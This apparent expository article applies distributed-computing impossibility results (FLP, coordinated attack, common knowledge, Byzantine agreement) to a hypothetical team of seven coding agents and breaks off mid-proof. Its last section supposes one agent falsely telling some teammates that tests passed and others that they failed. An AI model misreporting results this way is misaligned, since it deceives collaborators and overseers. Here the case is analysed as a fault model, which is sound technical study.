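# Theoretical limits on coordination among multiple learning agents

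## What an impossibility result says, and how to test whether it covers a system

Three older fields study how separate decision-makers coordinate. Distributed computing studies machines that work together over a network, communication complexity studies how many bits parties with separate inputs must exchange to compute a joint answer, and game theory studies players whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. All three contain impossibility results, which are proofs that no method of a stated kind can guarantee a stated outcome under stated conditions. They also contain lower bounds, which are proofs that every method of a stated kind needs at least a certain amount of some resource, such as messages, rounds or steps. Teams of AI agents that write software together run into the same kinds of problem, and their builders have begun to ask which of these theorems apply to them. A theorem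 applies to a system only if the system meets its assumptions, so most of the work is checking those assumptions against the system.

### Terms

An agent is a program that receives inputs and messages, keeps some memory, and chooses which messages to send and which actions to take. (Writers on distributed computing usually say "process" or "node", and game theorists say "player".) A learning agent is one that has learned its behaviour from data or reward, or is still learning it, instead of following rules that someone wrote out. A message is any information one agent sends to another.

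In a synchronous system, messages arrive within a known time, so the work can proceed in rounds. Every agent computes and sends its messages, and all of them arrive before the next round begins. In an asynchronous system, messages arrive eventually, with no bound on the delay. Synchronous protocols are much easier to design but cope less well with irregular timing in real systems, according to Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), the lecture notes of a Yale course.

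A fault is a departure from the behaviour the designer prescribed. An agent with a crash fault stops permanently, while an agent with a Byzantine fault may do or send anything.

Leslie Lamport first divided the desirable properties of such a system into safety and liveness in a 1977 paper, which *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems* (2020) cites as the origin of the terms. Safety means that the agents never make a wrong or conflicting decision. Liveness means that they eventually make one. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a team that never merges any code is safe. Paxos, a well-known algorithm for consensus (in which all non-faulty agents must agree on one validly proposed value), always guarantees safety but does not guarantee liveness. It is also hard to show by observation that a system lacks liveness. Aspnes gives the example of an email system that is supposed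 to eventually deliver or return every message. Even if a message has been missing for decades, the system could still deliver or return it later.

### The four parts of a theorem

In 1976 Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard were studying two agents that take turns with one resource, say a file that only one of them may edit at a time. The agents run asynchronously and communicate through a single shared variable, which either can read and rewrite in one uninterrupted step. How many values must the variable be able to hold? Two will do, "free" and "taken", if it does not matter that one agent may wait for ever. If every agent that asks must eventually get its turn, Cremers and Hibbard proved, two values are too few. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, recounts the result as her own introduction to the field. Small as it is, it has the same four parts as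 the famous theorems:

- The task: exclusive use of the file, and a turn for every agent that asks.
- The class of methods ruled out: every possible rule for reading and rewriting the variable.
- The conditions: asynchronous timing, one variable with two values, and no other channel between the agents.
- The guarantee denied: that the agents accomplish the task in every run the conditions allow.

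The theorem may no longer apply if any one of these conditions changes. Two values are enough if there is no requirement that every agent get a turn. Cremers and Hibbard gave a method that works with three values. The theorem also doesn't apply if the two agents have a message queue as well.

Nearly all the other impossibility proofs resemble this one. If a method existed, one could construct two runs that end with the same value in the variable and the first agent in the same internal state, because the variable has only two values. In one run the second agent is editing the file, and in the other it isn't trying to use it. The first agent must wait while the second is editing, but must eventually go ahead if the second isn't trying to use the file. Since the first agent has the same information in both runs, it does the same thing in both, which is a mistake in one of them. Lynch counted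 more than a hundred impossibility proofs in distributed computing and found that all of them rely on the idea that an agent that sees the same thing in two runs behaves the same in both.

### Why greater intelligence does not help, and where it does

That argument does not depend on what the first agent can work out. The standard models allow agents more computing power than any real computer has. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* treats an agent's local computation as an arbitrary mathematical function from its state and incoming messages to its next state and outgoing messages, in effect a giant lookup table. An agent in this model may even solve the halting problem, which means telling whether any given program will ever stop. No actual computer program can do this. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985), which proves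 the best known of these theorems, also allows each agent unlimited storage. A more capable language model is a different function from inputs to outputs, so a proof about all such functions covers it.

Agents with the same underlying model may be able to predict each other, but this makes up for missing messages less than one might hope. Under the theorems, a designer can usually write all the agents' programs together in advance, so each agent may already know exactly how the others will respond to any situation, but it doesn't know which situation they are in.

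Intelligence does help when it takes an agent outside a theorem's scope, where the theorem is still true but doesn't apply. Some theorems rule out only a restricted class of methods, such as learning rules that don't use the other players' payoffs, and an agent can use a method outside that class. A capable agent may also change the conditions, by setting a deadline or opening a second channel, or notice that a weaker task would serve the user just as well.

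### Worst cases and ordinary runs

An impossibility result shows that every method in a class fails in at least one run that the conditions allow. It does not show how often such runs occur, so a given method could fail once in a billion runs or every time.

Proofs generally find the bad run by imagining an adversary who knows the method and controls whatever the conditions leave open: the inputs, the order in which agents act, the delay of each message, and when an agent crashes. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, likens this to Murphy's Law and calls it "rather paranoid" outside security applications. His best example is the simplex method for linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear function under linear constraints. Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that on contrived problems the method takes time exponential in the number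 of variables. Yet it routinely solves problems with millions of variables. A comparison based only on worst cases would favor the ellipsoid method, the first algorithm for linear programming with a polynomial time guarantee, even though it is much slower than simplex in practice.

Something similar holds for coordination. Fischer and his co-authors proved that in an asynchronous system no deterministic method guarantees consensus if even one agent may crash. The Harvard lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain that an algorithm may cope with a particular single failure, but none copes with every possible single failure. *Fast Deterministic Consensus in a Noisy Environment* (Aspnes, 2018) shows how much this depends on the adversary that sets the schedule. It studies a simple deterministic algorithm for agents with shared memory. Agents that prefer 0 race against agents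 that prefer 1, stragglers join whichever side is ahead, and the race ends once one side has a clear lead. No schedule can make two agents decide differently, but an adversary with full control can keep the leaders of the two sides level forever, so that the race never ends. Aspnes added random noise from almost any distribution to the adversary's schedule and proved that the expected work per agent then grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

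Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result pointed to a need for more realistic models and less stringent requirements, and did not show that such problems cannot be "solved" in practice. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, make the same point about language-model agents. They saw a safeguard keep working beyond its proven limit, and explain that the limit means a strong enough adversary may exist, but theirs was not strong enough. Their agents also often failed to agree where theory guarantees that some algorithm succeeds, because the guarantee covers that algorithm and not the behavior of a prompted model.

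The worst case still matters. If someone hostile can influence the timing or the messages, the system faces a real adversary. Repetition can also make a rare failure likely. If each decision has an independent one in ten thousand chance of deadlock, a team that makes ten thousand decisions has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one deadlock.

### Bounds without constants

Lower bounds are often stated in asymptotic notation. Let T(n) be the amount of resources a method uses for n agents. As Roughgarden defines the symbols, T(n) = O(f(n)) means that there are positive constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. T(n) = Ω(f(n)) means the same with T(n) ≥ c·f(n). So O gives an upper bound on growth and Ω a lower bound, but neither specifies the values of c and n₀.

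A bound in Ω notation leaves unspecified its constant factor c and the size n₀ from which it holds. This hardly matters for a large network, but for a small team it can matter more than anything else in the theorem. Lynch, with Jim Burns and Michael Fischer, extended the shared-variable result from two agents to n, and found that the number of values the variable needs depends closely on how a fair turn is defined. If there must be a fixed limit on how often others may overtake a waiting agent, the variable needs at least n + 1 values, or eight for seven agents. If each agent need only get its turn eventually, the lower bound is Ω(√n), which gives no figure for seven agents unless c and n₀ are known. With c = 0.1 the bound would be about 0.26 values, which is no restriction, and with c = 10 it would be about 26. If n₀ is larger than seven, the bound does not apply to the team. Lynch mentions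 a further variant in which agents cannot remember what they did on earlier turns, which raises the lower bound to n/2, or four values for seven agents. This variant may apply to language models, since their operators often clear their context between jobs.

### Seven coding agents

For example, a user asks seven coding agents for one piece of software. The agents run on the same language model and share a message queue and a code repository, but each has its own context, the text it can take into account at one time.

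Teams like this have much in common with the systems in the older theorems. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, list four shared properties: each agent works from its own local context, agents communicate by messages, they work at the same time, and they make errors. They also acknowledge two differences. Language-model agents write to each other in natural language, which is open to interpretation, and their failures tend to be probabilistic errors of meaning, whereas the classical models assume well-defined faults. Timing fits better than one might expect for software that shares a machine. The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* observes that a message waits until the recipient has finished its current reasoning or tool call, and that nobody can bound how long either takes.

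The table sets out the team as a list of assumptions. Several entries are stipulations, and another team will need its own.

| Head | Assumptions about the seven agents |
|---|---|
| Memory | Each context has a limited length, and no agent can read another's. The repository keeps whatever the agents commit, and all seven can read it. |
| Messaging | Any agent can write to any other through the queue, under its own name. The queue loses nothing. An agent reads its messages only between steps of its own work, so the delay has no upper bound. |
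| Faults and adversaries | An agent may stop for good, for example in a tool call that never returns. An agent may misread the task and pass on false reports. No outsider controls an agent or the queue. |
| Training | All seven have the same weights, which stay fixed during the work. Each output is a random draw from the model's probabilities. The agents serve one user and have no separate rewards to pursue. |

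A single entry, the random draw, can determine whether the theorem of Fischer and his co-authors applies. If the operator switches the draw off, so that the same input always produces the same output, the team becomes a deterministic system with unbounded delays and a possible crash, and the theorem covers any attempt it makes at consensus. With the draw on, the theorem no longer applies. Michael Ben-Or showed in 1983 that agents which may flip coins can reach consensus with probability one under otherwise the same conditions. In outline, an agent that sees no clear majority picks its next vote at random. Brooker, who describes the method in *Distributed Consensus*, draws the general warning that a result of this kind shows that exactly one problem is impossible in exactly one system model. Ben-Or's guarantee, however, depends on agents flipping their coins at a particular step of a carefully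 designed protocol. Seven agents that merely word their messages a little differently each time don't have that guarantee, even though the theorem doesn't cover them.

### The dispute over smarter agents

In 2026 an open argument began over whether better models will outgrow such limits. A verification researcher wrote the blog post on multi-agentic development in reply to colleagues who held that the best remedy for poor coordination is to "just wait a few months" for the next model. The post argues that a prompt P is always ambiguous, so a set Φ(P) of programs would satisfy it. Each agent i writes a component φᵢ, and the work succeeds only if every φᵢ refines the same program φ in Φ(P), meaning that every component fits the same reading of the prompt. The post concludes that the agents face a consensus problem and that the theorems about consensus therefore apply to them, including the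 one for asynchronous systems and the rule that agreement is impossible once a third of the agents are Byzantine. On this view, the results are "invariant to model capability", so smarter agents may shrink the constants but cannot remove the bounds.

Critics replied that the post applies theorems without checking their conditions. Its statement of the asynchronous theorem includes the word "deterministic", but the post extends its conclusion to any multi-agent system, even though language models normally sample their outputs. Some added that teams of agents do ship software, which the author had conceded.

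The critics are right about the missing condition, and the post also overlooks another. In Fischer and colleagues' model, an agent can never change its output once it has entered it, whereas in a repository any agent can undo yesterday's commit. The post treats endless reverting, in which one agent picks a design and another reverses it, as a sign that the theorem applies, but it may equally be a sign that nobody told the agents who decides. The author is right on the central question, though. If a theorem does cover every method, it also applies to a more capable model, so waiting for one will not get around the limit.

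Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, takes a position between the two camps. Language-model agents hallucinate and behave probabilistically, so the mapping from distributed systems is not one-to-one, but Meiklejohn regards the underlying coordination problems as the same and would adapt the tools of distributed systems to them. Some team failures fall outside this dispute. Part 4 of the same series (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a benchmark on which agents exchanged all the right information but failed to combine it into an answer, a failure that a better model could well fix.

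The dispute lacks an entry-by-entry comparison, and the order of the entries somewhat affects how much work it takes. Messaging and stopped agents are the natural place to start, because their limits apply even to honest agents with a common goal. The requirements become stricter if an agent may also send wrong or deceptive messages. The next entries are whether identical agents can tell themselves apart and whether each can reach the whole team or only its neighbours. Divided information follows, including how many bits it requires the agents to exchange, and then whether they start from the same beliefs. Agents that learn separately from their own rewards face further limits even when every message arrives on time. The difficulty of computing a joint plan from partial views and limited memory can come last, since it remains even without the other problems. Settling these entries makes it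 possible to trace an observed failure either to a proven limit or to the agents themselves.

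## Late messages, lost messages and agents that stop

Honest agents with a common goal can still fail to coordinate if messages get lost or arrive late, or if an agent stops. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) traces the first impossibility proof in distributed computing to a problem Jim Gray formalized in 1978, in which messages can be lost.

### Two generals and the last message

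Two generals want to attack an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B now has the same worry, because A will attack only if the acknowledgement arrives. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Two coding agents would face the same problem if one had to change a server's interface at the same moment the other changed the client, and their queue sometimes dropped messages.

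Almeida (2013), in *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures*, a set of lecture slides, gives a precise version. The agents are deterministic, work in synchronous rounds and never crash. Each starts with 1 (ready) or 0 (not ready), and the channel may lose any number of messages. A protocol must meet three requirements:

- Agreement: no two agents decide differently.
- Validity: if all start with 0, they decide 0. If all start with 1 and every message arrives, they decide 1.
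- Termination: every agent eventually decides.

This is easy when no messages are lost. Each agent passes on every input it has heard of until all the agents hold the same set, and they attack if every agent is ready.

No protocol works if messages can be lost. Suppose one did. If A and B both start with 1 and every message arrives, both decide 1 by some round r, so messages after round r make no difference. If A's last message to B is lost, A can't tell, so A still decides 1, and by agreement B must too. If B's last message to A is also lost, B can't tell, so B still decides 1, and so must A. Repeating this removes every message, and both agents still decide 1. If B's input is then changed to 0, A can't tell because it receives no messages, so A still decides 1, and so must B. If A's input is also changed to 0, B can't tell, so B still decides 1, and so must A. Both agents have then started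 with 0 and decided 1, which violates validity.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explained the generals' trouble in terms of what they know about each other's knowledge. Eφ means "everyone knows φ", E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. The fact φ is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every k. Under any correct protocol, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. A correct protocol never lets one general attack alone, so each attacking general knows that the other is attacking too. Whenever both attack, then, both know that both are attacking. Both also know that this rule always holds, so they know that they both know it, and repeating the argument gives every higher level.

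Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. The first message tells B of the plan, the acknowledgement tells A that B knows, and no finite number of messages supplies all the levels. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that if the channel may lose messages, a fact can be common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time with no messages received. Since the generals don't attack without communication, they never attack. The theorem also holds for a channel that loses no messages but has no upper limit on delay, so it applies to the seven agents' queue.

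Even a small uncertainty about message delay can prevent two agents from reaching common knowledge. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, and the agents share no clock. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it. If they share an exact clock and the sender writes the time of sending into the message, its sending becomes common knowledge ε seconds after that time.

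Real systems still coordinate routinely, which Halpern and Moses explain by noting that common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, and few tasks need that. Consensus, for instance, lets agents decide at different times. For actions that need only happen within ε seconds of each other, a weaker state is enough, in which everyone comes to know the fact within an interval of ε seconds. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead revises the definition of common knowledge so that arguments based on it also apply in settings where the traditional kind never arises.

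Agents can also have common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses give the example of information that every processor has by virtue of belonging to the system. A rule is common knowledge in this way if all seven coding agents receive it in a prompt that lists all seven as recipients. (An agent here "knows" whatever follows from the information it has, whether or not it works it out.) Sending the rule separately to seven private inboxes, without listing the recipients, doesn't make it common knowledge, because no agent is told that the others have it.

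The practical solution for the interface change is to avoid needing the agents to act at the same time. One agent can put both halves of the change into a single commit, or the server can support the old interface until the client has switched to the new one.

### Adding a coin

Varghese and Lynch asked in 1996 how well agents can coordinate in a fixed number of rounds if they may flip coins. Their adversary chooses the inputs and which messages to lose, but can't see the coin flips. Their algorithm gives each agent a level that measures how much it knows about the others. Every agent starts at level 0 and moves to level l + 1 when it learns that all the others have reached level l. Almeida explains that the levels of two agents never differ by more than one, and that an agent's level equals the round number if no messages are lost.

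In the first round, one agent secretly draws a key uniformly at random from 1 to r and attaches it to its messages. After r rounds, each agent decides 1 if it knows that all inputs were 1 and its level is at least the key. Otherwise it decides 0. Two agents can disagree only if the key equals the higher of their levels. The adversary fixes the levels without seeing the key, so this happens with probability at most 1/r.

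Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved in 2026 that no algorithm can do better, because the adversary can always make the chance of disagreement at least 1/r. The proof uses the same chain of runs as before, but with probabilities. Let ε be the largest chance of disagreement the algorithm allows. Within one run, two agents' chances of deciding 1 can differ by at most ε, since otherwise they would disagree with probability greater than ε. An agent's chance of deciding 1 is the same in any two runs that look the same to it. Along the chain, the chance of deciding 1 must therefore rise from 0, when no messages arrive, to 1, when all do, in r steps of at most ε each, so ε is at least 1/r.

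This bound assumes that a single 0 among the inputs forces the agents to decide 0. Under Almeida's weaker rule, they must decide 0 only if every input is 0, so an agent that starts with 1 and hears nothing may still decide 1 with some small probability. That adds one step to the chain, and the bound becomes 1/(r + 1). Under either rule, reducing the risk to one in a thousand takes about a thousand rounds.

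Almeida objects that this adversary is a poor model of any real channel. It is far too hostile to represent ordinary losses. If a channel loses each message independently with probability 1/10, three copies of a message are all lost with probability only 1/1000. But the adversary is too weak to represent an attacker who can read messages, because that attacker would see the key and cut the channel at exactly the right level. The bound also depends on the pattern of losses. If at least one message gets through in each round, the lower bound that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum could prove shrinks to c·3⁻ʳ for some constant c.

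If agents have no deadline, they can handle message loss by resending each message until it is acknowledged. Cournier and Devismes (2026) note in *Consensus Algorithms* that any algorithm designed for fault-free operation can tolerate message loss if the links are "fair lossy", which roughly means that a link does not drop every copy of a message sent repeatedly. With resending, messages arrive late instead of being lost, but delay causes a separate problem when agents can also stop.

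### The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson

Fischer and colleagues assumed that the message system delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but that messages may take any amount of time and arrive in any order. One agent may crash, and the others cannot detect this. The agents have no synchronized clocks. They are deterministic, and each starts with 0 or 1.

The theorem is that no protocol can meet three requirements, which together are weaker than full consensus. Two agents must never decide differently in the same run. Both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes, which excludes the trivial protocol that always picks 0. At least one agent must eventually decide in every run where at most one agent crashes and all messages to working agents arrive.

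Some accounts give a weaker version of the theorem. *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* states that no deterministic protocol can ensure consensus "in bounded time". That would be true even if no agent could crash, since a single message may take arbitrarily long. It also leaves open the possibility that every run eventually ends, which the theorem rules out.

Without crashes, consensus would be easy, because each agent could wait for all seven inputs and apply a fixed rule to them. If one agent may have crashed, the others could wait forever for its input.

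In the proof, a configuration consists of every agent's internal state and all undelivered messages. In one step, a single agent receives a message (or finds none), changes its state and sends messages. A configuration is *undecided* ("bivalent" in the paper) if the team could still end up with either 0 or 1. Otherwise the outcome is settled, even if no agent knows it yet. The adversary tries to keep the team undecided for ever.

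At least one starting configuration is undecided, meaning that the inputs alone don't settle the outcome. To prove this, suppose the inputs always did settle it. We can list starting configurations from one that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1, changing one agent's input at a time. Somewhere in the list, two neighbours lead to different outcomes and differ only in the input of one agent, p. If p crashes before doing anything, the other six agents must still decide. They see exactly the same thing from both starts, so they reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption that the two starts lead to different outcomes.

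**A harmless delay.** Take any undecided configuration and any message m waiting for an agent p. The adversary must deliver m at some point, but can always let other steps happen first so that the team is still undecided after m arrives. To see why, suppose the contrary, that m settles the outcome whatever comes before it. It would sometimes settle on 0 and sometimes on 1, since the configuration is undecided. There would then be a configuration X and a single step s such that delivering m at X settles on, say, 0, while taking s first and then delivering m settles on 1. There are two cases:

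- *Another agent takes step s.* Then s and the delivery of m do not affect each other, so their order makes no difference. Delivering m and then taking s leads to the same configuration as taking s and then delivering m. But the outcome would be 0 by the first route and 1 by the second.
- *Agent p takes step s.* Let p pause at X. The others can't tell whether p has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. Then let p resume. If it receives m, the team is in a configuration that it could also have reached by delivering m at X and only then letting the others act, so their decision must be 0. If p takes s before it receives m, the same reasoning shows that their decision must be 1. But the others had already decided before p resumed, so it can't be both.

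The adversary now cycles through the agents repeatedly. At each agent's turn, it first schedules whatever other steps are needed to keep the team undecided, then delivers the oldest message waiting for that agent. Every message eventually arrives and every agent keeps running, but no agent ever decides.

No agent crashes in this endless run, but the possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the others must always be ready to decide without any one agent. Harvard's lecture notes give a shorter argument in which a server does crash. At some point, the next message one server receives settles the outcome, and if that server fails immediately afterwards, the others can't find out what the outcome was. Fischer and colleagues call a period when a single failure can have this effect a "window of vulnerability", and conclude that every asynchronous protocol for committing a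 database transaction has one.

According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, designers can make the chance of a run that never reaches a decision arbitrarily small. In *Safety-Liveness Exclusion in Distributed Computing*, Bushkov and Guerraoui treat the FLP theorem as a trade-off between safety and liveness. For a code repository, safety is usually more important, since a stalled decision tends to do less damage than two incompatible ones.

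### Ways out and what they assume

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways around the impossibility result: random choice, timing assumptions, failure detectors, and synchronization methods stronger than message passing. Fischer and colleagues gave a fifth, which applies when the failed agents stopped before the protocol began. The table shows how all five apply to seven agents.

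| Change to the conditions | What the agents rely on | Crashes that seven agents can survive | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only before the start | No agent stops once the protocol is running | 3 | The time of the decision |
| Known limit on delay | The limit always holds | 6 | Nothing, while the limit holds |
| Partial synchrony | A limit on delay holds eventually | 3 | The time of the decision |
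| Failure detector | Its reports eventually become good enough | 3 | The time of the decision |
| Random choice | Fair, independent coins | 3 | The time of the decision, which comes with probability one |
| Atomic shared object | The object never fails | 6 | Nothing, while the object works |

**Agents that never start.** An agent that fails at launch, perhaps because it has the wrong credentials, causes much less trouble than one that crashes later. In Fischer and colleagues' protocol with seven agents, each one that starts announces itself and waits to hear from three others. It then sends out its input and the names of those three, and waits for the same information from every agent it has now heard of, directly or indirectly. The agents that started can then all work out the same core group of at least four and apply a fixed rule to that group's inputs.

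If every message arrives within a known time limit, agents can use timeouts to detect crashes, because a missing message means its sender has crashed. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives a protocol that tolerates up to f crashes. In each of f + 1 rounds, every agent sends everyone all the inputs it knows. At least one round has no crash, and after it all surviving agents hold the same set of inputs, so a fixed rule gives them the same decision. No protocol can always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds if there are at least f + 2 agents. Agreement depends on the time limit, because if a message is late, its sender's input may reach some agents in time and not others, and they may decide differently.

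Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer removed this danger in 1988 with partial synchrony, in which either a limit on delay exists but nobody knows it, or a known limit starts to hold at some unknown time. (The blog post on multi-agentic development describes their idea as putting upper bounds on delays, which is closer to full synchrony.) In a typical protocol, a leader proposes a value and needs a majority to accept it. If the leader seems too slow, another takes over. The new leader must first ask a majority what they have accepted, then propose the most recently accepted value again, if there is one. Any two majorities of seven agents overlap, so the new leader will hear of any value that a majority has already accepted. A timeout that is too short therefore wastes time but can't produce two decisions. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer examined in more detail which synchrony conditions make consensus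 possible in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*.

**Failure detectors.** Chandra and Toueg put the timing assumption into a separate component that gives each agent a list of the others it suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong. One of their weaker versions need only satisfy two conditions: all surviving agents eventually suspect every crashed agent for good, and at least one surviving agent eventually stops being suspected by any of the others. With this detector, agents can reach consensus if fewer than half of them crash. The limit of one half remains even if the detector eventually stops making mistakes, because until then two halves of the team could each suspect the other of having crashed and decide separately. A purely asynchronous system can't provide such a detector, because agents could then use it to solve consensus. In practice, the detector relies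 on timeouts.

**Random choice.** Ben-Or, in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, showed that the coin-flipping protocol works as long as a majority keeps running, even against a scheduler that knows everything about the system. Brooker sets out its steps. For seven agents of which up to three may crash, one round goes as follows:

1. Each agent sends its current value to all, and waits for four such votes, its own included.
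2. If all four votes are for the same value v, it reports a majority for v. Otherwise it reports that it is unsure.
3. It waits for four reports. If all four give a majority for v, it decides v. If at least one does, it takes v into the next round. If none does, it flips a coin for its next value.

Two agents can't report majorities for different values in the same round, since each value would need four votes out of seven. If an agent decides v, four agents have reported a majority for v. Every other agent waits for four reports, so it receives at least one of these. Every agent still running therefore votes for v in the next round and decides it.

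Coin flips matter only while there is no majority. If all seven agents flip, their coins all match with probability 1/64, and the agents then decide in the next round. The probability that they never finish is zero, and in practice they rarely need many rounds. Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five agents and one possible crash, and many finished in the first round. The chosen value need not be the most common starting value. If four of five agents start with 0 and one with 1, the protocol may correctly decide 1.

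Ben-Or's agents have no deadline, so they never have to risk disagreeing. In coordinated attack, the agents must decide by a fixed round, so some risk of disagreement remains even if they use a coin. Ben-Or's analysis requires fair, independent coins, which the operating system's random number generator can supply. It is less clear whether seven copies of one language model would make independent choices if asked to pick at random, and this depends on how alike the copies are.

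### Which conditions the seven agents meet

The seven agents' queue doesn't lose messages, so the theorem about lost messages doesn't apply to it. But an operator can reintroduce losses without noticing if the software that runs an agent shortens the agent's context and drops a message the agent hasn't yet acted on.

The queue counts as asynchronous even though the agents cause the delay, not the network, because Fischer and colleagues assumed nothing about the speed of either. But the operator can change this through the software around the model. If that software ends every tool call after ten minutes, caps the length of each stretch of reasoning, and inserts waiting messages into the context after each step, the delay is bounded as long as the model itself responds in time. Outages and rate limits will sometimes push the delay past this bound, so partial synchrony is the most realistic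 description of such a team.

An agent whose tool call never returns has crashed in the theorem's sense, because it takes only finitely many steps. If the call returns after three hours, the agent was only delayed. The other agents can't tell these cases apart while they wait, and the proof relies on this.

The blog post suggests letting agents list the running processes on their shared machine, as a kind of failure detector. The main objection, given in the post's own footnote, is that a process may still exist while its agent hangs in an endless tool call. The other agents would then never suspect it, so the list fails the first of Chandra and Toueg's two conditions. A better detector would suspect any agent that has completed no step for, say, twenty minutes. This catches every hung agent but sometimes suspects a working one, which the protocols tolerate if the time limit grows after each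 mistake. The operator can also kill any suspected agent, which makes the suspicion true but loses some work when the suspicion was wrong.

Language models can reach consensus through a tool that takes each agent's choice, runs an ordinary consensus program and returns the winning choice. Given the failures that Anand and Pappas saw in prompted agents, this is safer than having the models run a consensus protocol themselves.

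### The repository as referee

The last row of the table is the simplest to use. Maurice Herlihy showed in 1991 that shared objects differ in how many agents they allow to reach consensus when any number of the agents may crash. This number is the object's consensus number, and it ranks objects in a hierarchy:

- *Ordinary variables, which agents can only read and write, have consensus number 1.* In outline, if two agents write to the same variable, the second write erases the evidence of the first, so a surviving agent can't tell who came first.
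- *A test-and-set flag has consensus number 2.* It sets itself and reports whether it was already set. With two agents, the one that finds it set knows that the other won, and can read the proposal that the other posted beforehand. With three, it doesn't know which of the other two won.
- *A compare-and-swap object has no upper limit.* In one indivisible step, it replaces its value with a new one only if its current value is the one the agent expected.

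Consensus with compare-and-swap takes a few lines of code. The agents share an object that starts empty. Each agent tries to replace "empty" with its own proposal, then reads the object and decides on the value it finds. Only the first attempt succeeds, so all agents decide on the same value. Every agent finishes in two steps, even if all the others have crashed. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* puts objects "where the first write wins" at the top of the hierarchy. This algorithm is consistent with the result of Fischer and colleagues, because their agents can only send messages and have no shared object that is sure to keep working.

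A Git server offers almost exactly this operation. A push names the commit the agent believes a branch points to and the commit it should point to next. The server makes the change only if the branch hasn't moved, and creating a new branch works the same way. If the seven agents must agree on a date format, their common prompt can instruct each of them to write its choice in a commit and try to create a branch called decision/date-format. The first agent to succeed decides the format. The others receive a rejection, fetch the branch and follow it. An agent that hangs before or after its push doesn't delay the others, and if it resumes three hours later and pushes an old proposal, the server rejects it.

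This works only if nobody can change the branch afterwards, so the operator must switch off forced pushes and deletion. It also helps to give each decision its own branch, because on the main branch an unrelated commit can make an agent's push fail. The agent must then fetch, merge and try again, and a slow agent could fail every time even though some agent always succeeds.

In return, the team has to trust the server to stay up, keep every update it has accepted and show all agents the same history. If it stops, all seven wait. The operator can run copies of the server on several machines, but those copies must agree on the order of updates, so the theorem of Fischer and colleagues applies to them. The problem of reaching agreement has moved from seven improvising agents to a few machines running a well-tested protocol with timeouts, which is usually an improvement.

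According to the blog post, a repository doesn't solve the problem, because when one design wins, agents that built on another must redo their work or resolve conflicts, and some work is lost. This is true, but wasted work doesn't make coordination impossible, and agents can avoid much of the waste by settling shared choices before they build on them. A more serious limit is that the server compares commits without interpreting their meaning. It can make seven agents adopt the same sentence about dates, but it can't stop one of them from misreading the sentence or telling the others that the branch contains something else.

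## Agents that send wrong or deceptive messages

The repository shows every agent the same commits, but agents also send each other private messages, which can be false. Suppose one of the seven coding agents runs the test suite, then tells three of the others that it passed and the remaining three that it failed. This is equivocation, sending different messages to different recipients when all should receive the same one. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that a group of three processors cannot reliably outvote one faulty member that equivocates, though engineers had once assumed it could.

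Two years later Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, reduced the matter to passing on one agent's value. A commander sends a value to its lieutenants, and any of them may be Byzantine, including the commander. Two conditions must hold:

- All honest lieutenants settle on the same value.
- If the commander is honest, they settle on the value it sent.

A method for this task also gives consensus if each agent takes a turn as commander and sends its own input. All honest agents, meaning those that follow the protocol, then hold the same list of inputs and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote. The setting is synchronous, so agents can tell when a message is missing. Every message also arrives unaltered, and its recipient knows who sent it.

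### Three agents, one of them Byzantine

Suppose commander A tells lieutenant C that the tests passed, but lieutenant B tells C, "A told me they failed." C cannot tell whether B is lying or A sent the lieutenants different messages. C must accept "passed", because A may be honest. If A did tell B "failed", B must accept "failed" for the same reason, so the two honest lieutenants end up with different values.

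Lamport and colleagues thought this argument correct but told readers to distrust it, because they had seen equally plausible arguments for false results. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt published a short rigorous proof in 1986. Suppose that some consensus protocol lets A, B and C tolerate one Byzantine agent, and that honest agents must decide 0 if they all start with 0, and 1 if they all start with 1. Take two copies of each agent's program and connect the six in a ring, in the order A₀, B₀, C₀, A₁, B₁, C₁ and back to A₀. The copies marked 0 start with 0 and those marked 1 start with 1. Every copy has one neighbour of each other kind, so it can't tell the ring from an ordinary team of three. Now compare three pairs of neighbours with real teams:

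- B₀ and C₀ see what honest B and C would see if both started with 0 and a Byzantine A imitated the other four copies. They must both decide 0.
- A₁ and B₁ see what honest A and B would see if both started with 1 and C was the imitator. They must both decide 1.
- C₀ and A₁ see what honest C and A would see if B was the imitator. They must agree.

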